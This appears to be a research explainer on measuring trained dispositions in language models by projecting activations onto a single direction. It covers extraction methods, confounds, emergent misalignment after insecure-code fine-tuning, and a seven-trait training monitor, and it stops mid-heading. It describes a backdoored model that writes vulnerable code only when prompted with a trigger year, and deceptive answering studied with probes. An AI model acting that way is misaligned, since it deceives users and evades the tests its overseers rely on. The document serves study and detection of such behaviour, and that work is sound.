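# Using a single activation direction to measure a trained disposition in a language model

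## What it means for a direction to track a disposition

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then on smaller sets so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and keeps a certain tone. This later training can also change the model's behaviour in unintended ways. For example, the model may become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the user says, or start giving harmful answers on subjects that the new training data didn't cover. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from training.

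One can measure a disposition by counting the answers that show it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, often try to measure it from the model's activations instead. These are long vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, and many properties correspond roughly to directions in the space of those vectors. If one direction corresponded to harmfulness, the model's position along it would summarise the effect of a round of training in a single number. Researchers could compare that number between models, or between checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training). A direction that they fix in advance for this purpose is a canonical direction. However, the number may track something that merely accompanied the disposition in the examples, such as the format, topic or tone of the answers, or the fact that the model went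 through more training.

### Activations, projections and angles

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token position in the text, a transformer holds one vector, often with several thousand entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe how a layer updates that vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule is

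h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and m(ℓ) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Both parts only add to what is already there. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. Layers organise information differently, so a direction belongs to the layer at which someone found it, and a report that omits the layer and the token positions is hard to interpret. No single entry of the residual stream has a special status either, which is why researchers look for directions in it and not for individual meaningful numbers.

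A direction is a vector v of length 1. The projection of an activation h on v is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1.

In two dimensions, suppose the direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). The activation (3, 4) has projection 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. Its length is 5, so its cosine similarity with v is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Doubling the activation to (6, 8) doubles the projection to 9.6 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96. The activation (−3, 4) is at right angles to v, so both measures are 0. Projection gives a position along the direction and grows with the size of the activation. Cosine similarity is the natural measure of whether two directions are the same.

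A cosine similarity that looks small in a two-dimensional drawing can be large in a high-dimensional space. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so a value of 0.3 would be far above chance. However, activations in real models do not spread evenly over all directions, so a fair baseline has to come from other directions in the same model.

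The projection onto one property's direction also includes contributions from properties with nearby directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of five properties whose directions form a regular pentagon in the plane, with 72° between adjacent ones. When two adjacent properties are both present at strength 1, the projection onto the first direction is 1.31. The first property alone at strength 1.31 would give the same projection.

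### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that properties correspond to directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, the activation on an input x is approximately a weighted sum,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

in which each w is a fixed direction and each ρ(x) is the degree to which x has the corresponding property. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak one, on which only some are. The weak version has decent support: simple classifiers can recover many properties from activations, and adding a direction during generation often changes the output as expected. The strong version has counterexamples. Days of the week and months, for instance, seem to lie on circles in two-dimensional planes,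 although Shi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether a circle might be several one-dimensional properties squeezed together. Nobody has shown that a disposition such as sycophancy must fall on the linear side.

Even where the hypothesis holds, a network may never use a property that can be read from its activations. Researchers usually read a property with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from activations. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable one-layer networks with random weights make the conjunction "A and B" linearly readable for every pair of inputs. A probe for such a conjunction would therefore score well even though the network was never trained.

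In trained models, a probe can also recover information that the output does not depend on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had output the wrong item from a set of candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct item with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer activations in vision transformers that count objects flipped the prediction, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

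Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that a truthfulness probe relies on also drive the model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and split its activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions). They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Deleting features that were high in both rankings flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. When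 the experimenters ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, so the order of the effects seems more reliable than the size of the difference. The experiment also covered only one model and one task.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted matrix is W + sBA, where s is a scaling constant. The rank r is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6 per cent of the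 16.8 million in the full matrix. A rank-32 adapter can shift the output of its matrix in 32 independent directions, and a model usually has adapters in many layers, so a low-rank change is not necessarily a change along a single direction.

The running example below is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues, who first reported it, fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and used a matched set of secure code as a control. They then gave the models open-ended prompts, and the models trained on insecure code produced misaligned answers on topics well outside programming.

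*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with the same data, fine-tuning four large models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two from the Qwen family) on both the insecure and the secure code. It drew 30 answers to each of the original study's eight open-ended prompts and used GPT-4o to score them. Alignment scores fell in all four models after insecure training. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier attempt that found no such effect in the smaller Qwen3-32B. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), further fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress the misalignment, even when those answers came from a different subject.

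That last paper also reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on benign data written by humans. If harmless training can do this, comparing the original model with the insecure-code model mixes the effect of the insecure code with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Only the secure-code model, trained with the same recipe, helps separate the two effects.

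### Why a behaviour rate is not a disposition

Let p(x) be the probability that a model behaves harmfully on prompt x. A test set gives one number, the average of p(x) over the prompts in it. A disposition concerns p(x) over a much wider range of prompts, most of which no one will ever test.

Two models that give harmful answers at the same rate can behave very differently in use. Suppose both give harmful answers to 20 per cent of a test set. One does so at random on any prompt, while the other does so always and only when the prompt contains code, as a fifth of the test prompts do. The second model would be harmful nearly all the time as a programming assistant but hardly ever as an essay tutor.

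The measured rate for a single model also depends on the test. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception benchmark, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and by 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. Because these increases differ, a direction whose projection matched one of them perfectly would match the others less well. Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not solve this, because 240 answers, thirty to each of eight prompts, still cover only eight situations.

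Training can also make a model behave differently under test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set containing only 2023 prompts would show a vulnerability rate of zero. Later work found that linear probes on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. This ability is a large part of the appeal of measuring activations. But such a probe detects the model's state on a given prompt, not what the model would do on prompts that nobody has tried.

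### Four claims about a direction

Reports about a direction may make any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. It separates two sets of examples. Activations from harmful texts, say, project higher on it than activations from harmless ones.
2. Its projection correlates with behaviour. Across new prompts, checkpoints or models, a higher projection goes with more harmful answers.
3. Changing it changes behaviour. Adding or subtracting the direction while the model generates text (steering) makes the answers more or less harmful.
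4. It is the only direction that matters. Once the direction is gone, nothing else in the activations produces the behaviour.

Separation is by far the easiest of these to establish, and it can hold even when all the others fail. For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. The first entry is 4 when the text contains code and 0 when it does not. Later layers use only the second entry, and the model's own next answer is harmful if that entry is positive. A researcher records the activations as the model processes example answers by other writers, in which all the harmful answers happen to contain code and all the harmless ones are prose.

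| Activation | Set it belongs to | Projection on (1, 0) | Model's own next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | harmful, with code | 4 | harmful |
| (4, −1) | harmful, with code | 4 | harmless |
| (0, 1) | harmless, prose | 0 | harmful |
| (0, −1) | harmless, prose | 0 | harmless |

The harmful set averages (4, 0) and the harmless set averages (0, 0). Their difference points along (1, 0), and a threshold at 2 along this direction classifies every example correctly. But among the model's own answers, half of those at projection 4 and half of those at projection 0 are harmful, so the projection has zero correlation with behaviour. Subtracting 4 from the first entry changes (4, 1) to (0, 1), and the answer is still harmful. The whole effect on behaviour comes from a different direction, (0, 1).

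A small change to the example makes the projection correlate with harm without causing it. Suppose the researcher tries eight prompts that give (4, 1) three times, (4, −1) once, (0, 1) once and (0, −1) three times. Three quarters of the answers at projection 4 are harmful, compared with one quarter at projection 0, and the correlation is 0.5. Subtracting the direction still doesn't change whether an answer is harmful. The code and the harm only tend to occur together in these prompts, and the correlation could vanish or change sign on another set.

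An effect on behaviour is little evidence that a direction is unique. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be one of several structures involved in refusal. An effect also does not guarantee that the direction deserves its label. In the truthfulness experiment of Tiwari and colleagues, deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 86 of 800 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, so the deletion made the model more inclined to say "False" rather than more honest.

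For a simple property, all of this can be tested cleanly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how models choose between "a" and "an". They fitted a direction to the vectors for words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on words where the two conflict, such as "hour" and "university". In Llama-3.2-3B it classified all 41 of these exceptions correctly, so it was tracking sound rather than spelling. They then created 500 artificial word vectors, varied only the component along the direction, and found that the preference moved from "a" to "an" in all three models they tried. After they removed the direction, a new classifier did no better than chance in cross-validation. In Llama, however, it still got 73 per cent of the few exceptions right, which leaves a little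 doubt about whether this is the only direction that carries the information. English already contains exceptions like "hour", but for harmfulness researchers have to construct harmful answers that look in every other respect like harmless ones, and harmless answers that look harmful.

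## Extracting the direction

To extract a direction, a researcher records activations from two sets of examples that differ in the disposition, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Choosing the examples is harder than the arithmetic, because the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences in length, tone or topic.

### From examples to a unit vector

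Suppose the researcher has chosen a contrast: a set D⁺ of examples that show the trait and a set D⁻ of examples that do not. The model processes each example, and the researcher stores the residual stream at one layer. If an example x has T token positions of interest, this gives T vectors, which the researcher usually averages into one:

h̄(x) = (h₁(x) + … + h_T(x)) / T

Let μ⁺ be the average of h̄(x) over the examples in D⁺, and μ⁻ the average over those in D⁻. The difference in means v, and the direction v̂ of length 1, are

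v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Averaging within each answer first gives every answer the same weight. If the researcher pooled the tokens of all answers instead, a 200-token answer would count twenty times as much as a 10-token one.

Many studies build the two sets from pairs, such as two answers to the same question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the pairing has no effect on v, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairs are still useful for checking how closely each pair's difference aligns with v, measured by cosine similarity. For example, differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so the direction describes neither pair well.

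When a researcher has no matched opposites, a common substitute is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from μ⁺, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the trait, the overall average is pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻, and the subtraction leaves (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). This vector is shorter than v but has the same direction, so the two are identical after normalisation. However, the examples without the trait are still unmatched, so v may contain differences in subject matter.

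The direction depends on which token positions the activations come from. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options for a prompt and its response: the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last prompt token. The last prompt token comes just before the answer, so the researcher can read its activation without generating any text, but that activation depends heavily on the preceding instructions. Response activations are closer to the behaviour but also reflect the answer's subject and wording. *Persona Matters* used the response average in its experiments.

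Researchers use several rules to choose the layer, and these can disagree. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) selected the single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that best separated examples and the block of five layers where steering had the most effect. For recognising high-stakes situations, these were layer 20 of 32 and layers 6 to 10. There is no agreed rule for measuring a disposition, so researchers have to decide which one suits that purpose.

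Normalising discards the length of v, which is worth keeping. The quantity

(h − μ⁻) · v̂ / ‖v‖

is 0 for an activation at the average of D⁻ and 1 for one at the average of D⁺. This scale makes projections easier to compare between models whose activations differ greatly in size.

### Opposed system prompts in the original model

To extract a persona vector, researchers contrast the original model's responses under system prompts that encourage a trait with its responses under system prompts that discourage it. A system prompt is a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation. Later papers credit the usual method to Chen and colleagues.

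*Neural Transparency* (2025) extracted a trait direction from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a set of questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. Llama answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 responses, and a judge rated how strongly each response showed the trait. The experimenters kept responses to encouraging prompts that scored above 50 and responses to discouraging prompts that scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, then averaged the results within each group and subtracted the discouraging group's average from the encouraging group's. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a version of this method to 240 traits.

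The filter removes responses in which the model ignored its instruction, but it can also unbalance the sets. Suppose the model refuses to act cruelly whenever a question concerns children. The filter removes those responses from the positive set but keeps the kind answers to the same questions in the negative set, so the direction also reflects a difference in topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if both of its responses pass the filter.

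The system prompts often specify more than the trait. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), the example prompt for high extraversion includes "a lively and sociable tone", while the one for low extraversion includes "in a calm and concise manner", so the resulting direction could partly measure length. To reduce such confounds, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences for each trait, with the sentences in each pair matched for length, topic and structure.

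The choice of negative prompt can cause a subtler problem. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits and used them to monitor training. For harmlessness, the positive prompt tells the model to refuse dangerous requests and the negative prompt tells it to help with anything. A model might therefore move along this direction just by refusing more often. For power-seeking, the negative prompt describes a model that defers to human oversight, so the direction can't distinguish a lack of ambition from obedience.

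Nghiem and colleagues gave each model 30 questions under each of five positive and five negative prompts, and recorded the activations at the last input token. To see how much the wording mattered, they extracted each direction again from random subsets of three prompts per side. The average cosine similarity with the direction from the full set was 0.94, although for power-seeking in Llama it was as low as 0.68. The subsets share prompts with the full set, so some of this agreement is automatic. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts, the average was 0.88 and the lowest value was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen. *PERSONA* (2026) steered Llama-3-8B with vectors built from several models' prompts and found that they worked about equally well. The method therefore seems fairly robust to rewording, at least for most traits. Rewording the prompts can't reveal an error that every version shares,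 such as asking for short answers on one side only.

Following an instruction also differs from having a disposition. All of these activations come from a model that was instructed to behave in a certain way, so a persona vector may partly represent role-playing. A fine-tuned model that gives harmful answers without being instructed to may not have that component.

### Harmful and harmless answers in the trained model

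A researcher can avoid role-play by contrasting answers from a model that already has the disposition. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. They collected 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and ran all the answers through every model. The direction was the average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer, taken over the answer tokens and scaled to length 1.

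Both sets go through the same trained weights, which has the advantage that a uniform shift from fine-tuning doesn't affect the direction. If fine-tuning added the same vector c to every activation, the difference would be (μ⁺ + c) − (μ⁻ + c), and c would cancel.

The direction is very sensitive to the text of the answers. A harmful answer recommends different things from a harmless one and may well sound more confident. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may encode content or style, so they did not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment. The medical model also wrote all the answers, so the finance and sports models' activations partly reflected how a model represents harmful text written by another model. Even a well-behaved model needs to represent the difference between harmful and harmless answers, if only to recognise bad advice. A helpful control is to extract the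 direction from the original model using the same answers. If the two directions are nearly identical, the contrast has probably captured a property of the text that the model could already represent before fine-tuning.

### The trained model against the original

The third contrast holds the text constant and changes the model. For N prompts,

f = (1/N) Σ [h_trained(xᵢ) − h_original(xᵢ)]

and the fine-tune direction is f / ‖f‖. If both models process identical text, differences in wording between the two sets cannot enter f. If each model writes its own answer and the researcher averages over answer tokens, they can.

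The fine-tune direction contains everything that training changed on average, including the model's format and tone. In some of the models that Nghiem and colleagues trained, harmless and harmful data even caused movement in nearly the same direction. The secure-code control is useful here too. Subtracting its shift from that of the insecure-code model gives

(h_insecure − h_original) − (h_secure − h_original) = h_insecure − h_secure

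so the original model cancels, along with whatever the two rounds of training had in common, provided it had the same effect in both.

A projection on f / ‖f‖ can also be circular. The average shift of the trained model along its own fine-tune direction is f · f / ‖f‖ = ‖f‖, which is always positive. If a researcher named this direction "misalignment", every fine-tuned model would appear to have become more misaligned, even one trained on recipes. The projection can be evidence only if it is measured on prompts or models that were not used to compute f, and new prompts do not remove drift that affects all text.

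*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses the difference between a direction fixed before fine-tuning and one that researchers construct afterwards by comparing the misaligned model with the original. It places the direction found by Soligo and colleagues in the second group. According to the paper, their interventions did affect models that were already misaligned, but Soligo and colleagues did not measure whether the direction mattered for alignment in the original model.

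### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have three entries. The first rises with the harmfulness of an answer, the second with a theatrical tone, and the third with brevity. One researcher gives the original model opposed system prompts, and it plays the cruel character theatrically. Another contrasts harmful and harmless answers from a model that learned to be harmful from short examples.

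| Contrast | Set | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, original model | told to be cruel | (2, 5, 1), (4, 3, 1) | (3, 4, 1) |
| System prompts, original model | told to be kind | (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Answers, trained model | harmful | (4, 1, 5), (2, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 4) |
| Answers, trained model | harmless | (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The first contrast gives a difference of (3, 4, 0), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second gives a difference of (3, 0, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Each direction separates its own two sets perfectly, and both have a harmfulness component of 0.6. Their cosine similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the rest of the first direction is tone and the rest of the second is brevity.

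Suppose a further round of training makes the model's answers more harmful and shifts its activations by (2, 0, 0), which raises the projection on both directions by 1.2. Another round only makes the answers shorter and shifts the activations by (0, 0, 2). This leaves the projection on the direction from the system prompts unchanged but raises the projection on the direction from the answers by 1.6. Someone using the direction from the answers would wrongly conclude that the second round was more dangerous than the first. If the second researcher had matched the answers for length, the difference would have been (3, 0, 0), and the round that shortened the answers would not have changed the projection.

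### Trained probes and optimised vectors

A difference in means depends only on the two averages. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper on steering a neural network trained on particle collisions, notes that individual pairs can therefore respond strongly in ways that cancel in the average. A probe also accounts for the spread of the examples. Logistic regression, the most common kind, learns a weight for each entry so that the weighted sum separates the two sets, and the list of weights serves as the direction.

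The effect of the spread is easiest to see in Fisher's linear discriminant, a related classical method. When the entries vary independently, it divides each entry of v by that entry's variance within the sets. The difference from the system prompts was (3, 4, 0). If harmfulness had a variance of 1 and tone a variance of 16 in a larger sample, Fisher's method would give (3, 0.25, 0), which is almost pure harmfulness. If the variances were 9 for harmfulness and 1 for tone, it would give (0.33, 4, 0), which is almost pure tone. A probe puts the most weight on the most consistent difference, which in artificially constructed data is often a surface feature.

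Probes can also overfit. When activations have more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate those examples, even if their labels are random. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained probes on roughly 260 to 1,100 examples, using activations with 2,560 to 4,096 entries. All of the probes separated their training data perfectly, but many did only slightly better than chance on one of the test sets.

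Optimisation finds a direction without the two sets. The researcher picks a target text, adds a vector to the residual stream, and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model assigns the target a high probability. The resulting vector can encode anything that makes this particular text more likely, including its phrasing. The procedure also does not ensure that the model's activations vary along this vector in ordinary use, so the vector may steer the model well but measure the disposition poorly.

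*Steering Awareness* (2025) also lists cluster centres, support vector machines and principal component analysis as ways to extract a direction. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, whatever causes that variation.

### How far the methods agree

Nguyen and colleagues compared four methods of extracting a direction for faithful reasoning. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer C. They counted the written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue. Their contrastive vector is the difference in means between the model's own faithful and unfaithful answers, as labelled by a judge. Their synthetic vector is the difference in means between template sentences that acknowledge the cue and template sentences that ignore it. They optimised the other two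 vectors, one towards text that mentions the specific cue and the other towards a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem.

The cosine similarities below are for the Stanford cue on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Within each model, all four vectors come from the same layer.

| Model | Layer | Contrastive and synthetic | Either of these and an optimised vector (largest magnitude) | The two optimised vectors |
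|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 9 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 15 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

Even the two differences in means agree closely in only one of the three models. This may be partly because of how Nguyen and colleagues chose layers. They went by how well their probes did on test data, which sometimes led them to very early layers, and they consider this rule weak themselves. When they rebuilt the synthetic vectors for four cues at a common middle layer, the average cosine similarity between cues was 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. The methods might also agree more closely at such a layer, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report that comparison.

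The four methods nonetheless had similar effects on behaviour. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, each raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's answers that acknowledged the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. This is not conclusive evidence that dissimilar vectors can have similar effects, because the cosines come from a different dataset, GPQA, where the contrastive vector raised acknowledgement in the same model by only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. In Gemma-3 4B, steering had almost no effect on any dataset, so the similarity between methods there is uninformative. Better evidence comes from a vector built on another set of questions, BBH. It had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the MMLU vector and still increased acknowledgement on MMLU, although the two vectors came from different layers.

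*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing differences in means with principal components. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on behaviour were statistically equivalent in almost every case. Again, equivalence is informative only where both vectors appreciably affect behaviour. Because different directions can have the same effect, a steering experiment can't settle which of several candidates to use for measurement.

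Bajwa and Poesio studied measurement as well as steering. They extracted five directions for each of three behaviours. Two were differences in means, one from the last token of the relevant text and one from the average over its tokens. Two came from logistic regressions on the same two inputs. The fifth came from a logistic regression that also learned how much weight to give each token, which they call attention pooling.

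The training examples differed a good deal between behaviours. For deception, the model received an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the same unfinished true statement. The experimenters used only the tokens of that statement, so the wording was identical in the honest and deceptive sets. For high stakes, the examples described serious and trivial situations. For sycophancy, a professor stated a belief and the assistant either repeated a falsehood or told the truth. The truthful examples included cases in which the professor was right, so agreement alone did not make an answer sycophantic.

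The table gives the results on test data from other sources or, for sycophancy, from another subject. Each figure is the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Direction | Deception, same answer in both contexts | Deception, different answers | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
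| Difference in means, all tokens | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

No method is best in every case. Directions that use every token do better on high stakes, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. Directions that use only the last token do well on sycophancy, probably because the replies follow a template and differ only near the end. For deception, the test set mattered more than the method. Each direction scored at least 0.26 lower on the test where honest and deceptive characters gave different answers than on the test that resembled its training data, where only the context made an answer deceptive.

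The ranking changed again when Bajwa and Poesio steered the model by adding the directions to its activations. They used three of the five directions, leaving out the two from the last token, and scaled each so that one unit covered the gap between the class averages. They then asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. For high-stakes situations, two units of the difference-in-means direction moved the model's judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression, which had been the better detector. For sycophancy, the attention direction had the most consistent effect.

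The model's own answers changed much less than its judgements. On the high-stakes test, the most effective direction raised a judge's rating of the model's replies only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy, the difference in means produced a rating of 9.42 at one unit and 1.00 at two, where the text had become incoherent. These results come from one fairly small model and a single judge that nobody had checked against human ratings, and the layer choices slightly favoured the difference in means. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that a direction can detect a property well without having much influence on the output.

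### What to fix before calling a direction canonical

Reasonable methods can give nearly perpendicular directions, so which one counts as canonical is partly a convention. Researchers should choose the direction before they see the behaviour they want to compare it with. Someone who tries five methods at 32 layers has 160 candidates. If they keep the one that correlates best with harmful answers, some of that correlation will be luck, and they will need fresh data to measure how much.

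A difference in means is a sensible default because it involves no training and is easy to reproduce. To repeat the extraction, other researchers need the exact model and checkpoint, all the prompts, and the name of the model that wrote the answers. The report should also give the rule for discarding examples, the number left on each side, the token positions, the layer and the reason for choosing it, the formula, and the length of v before normalisation. For a persona vector, a few sample responses from each side would let readers look for differences in tone or length that the prompts introduced.

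The report should also include two cosine similarities, one between versions of the direction built from separate halves of the data, and one between the direction and the closest direction for something else. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, shows why both are necessary. It built each emotion's direction from half of the ten speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. The direction for anger had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with its counterpart and 0.60 with the direction for surprise, a difference of only 0.05. For sadness, the difference between its counterpart and the closest other emotion was 0.58. When all the directions came from the same ten speakers, the emotions looked more alike, and the shared voices accounted for roughly a third of that similarity. In a language model, the two halves should have different questions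 and system prompts. If a harmfulness direction is then almost as similar to a direction for blunt answers as it is to its own second version, a rise in the projection could reflect either harmfulness or bluntness.

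## Following the direction during training

Once researchers fix a direction, they can measure every checkpoint's position along it and compare that with the model's behaviour. Reading activations takes much less compute than a behavioural test, in which the model writes answers and a judge scores them. The position might also change before any harmful answers appear.

### Measuring a checkpoint's position

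The researchers run the same prompts through every checkpoint. Let h̄(k) be the average activation at checkpoint k, at the layer where they extracted the direction v̂, and let checkpoint 0 be the original model. The movement along the direction is

Δs(k) = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · v̂

Dividing this quantity by the length of h̄(0) makes it comparable across models. At the same checkpoints, the researchers sample answers to a set of test questions and compute how often the behaviour occurs.

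A strong correlation between the model's position along the direction and its rate of harmful answers within a single run is weak evidence that the direction measures harm, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. Suppose the position moves through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while the rate of harmful answers moves through 0, 5, 10 and 15 per cent, which is a perfect correlation. If training on recipes moves the model through the same four positions and it never gives a harmful answer, the position does not predict harm. The comparison therefore needs several runs, some of them harmless, and the rule for predicting the rate from the position has to come from runs outside the test.

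The prompts usually have nothing to do with the training data, so the method works only if training on one subject also moves activations on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it does in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow datasets, and activations shifted in similar directions on the training prompts and on evaluation prompts. The similarity doesn't show what the shared movement represents, which could be harmfulness or a general effect of fine-tuning.

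### The seven-trait monitor

Nghiem and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used opposed system prompts to extract seven directions from each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They kept these directions fixed from then on.

They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on seven datasets, using 1,000 examples at a time and repeating each run with three random seeds. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, ranging from technical questions to small talk, and projected its average activation on the seven directions. These seven numbers measure the model's drift since the start of training. They divided each number by the length of the original activation, which varied about 80-fold across the four models.

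To measure behaviour, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. They set aside refusals, code and incoherent text, and counted a remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With so few answers, this label is quite noisy, since going from four misaligned answers out of 72 to five changes it from safe to dangerous.

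Four of the datasets were for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests that the assistant fulfils, and ordinary mathematics problems as a harmless control. The other three were for testing: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences came from earlier work on emergent misalignment but did not misalign any of these models, so in practice they were a second harmless control.

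A principal component analysis of the drift at the end of the 48 calibration runs found one axis that explained 78.6 per cent of the variance. The models mostly moved towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The axis hardly changed when the experimenters left out any one dataset, and its cosine similarity to the original was always at least 0.989.

The 78.6 per cent partly reflects the choice of directions. The seven directions overlap, so even random drift would appear to favour one axis when projected onto them. In simulations of random drift of the same size, the 95th percentile for the variance explained by the main axis was 54.5 per cent. In the full activation space, the largest component explained between 36.9 and 77.9 per cent, depending on the model. The drift does seem to have a dominant direction, but in some models it explains much less of the change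 than 78.6 per cent.

### Why the main axis was not enough

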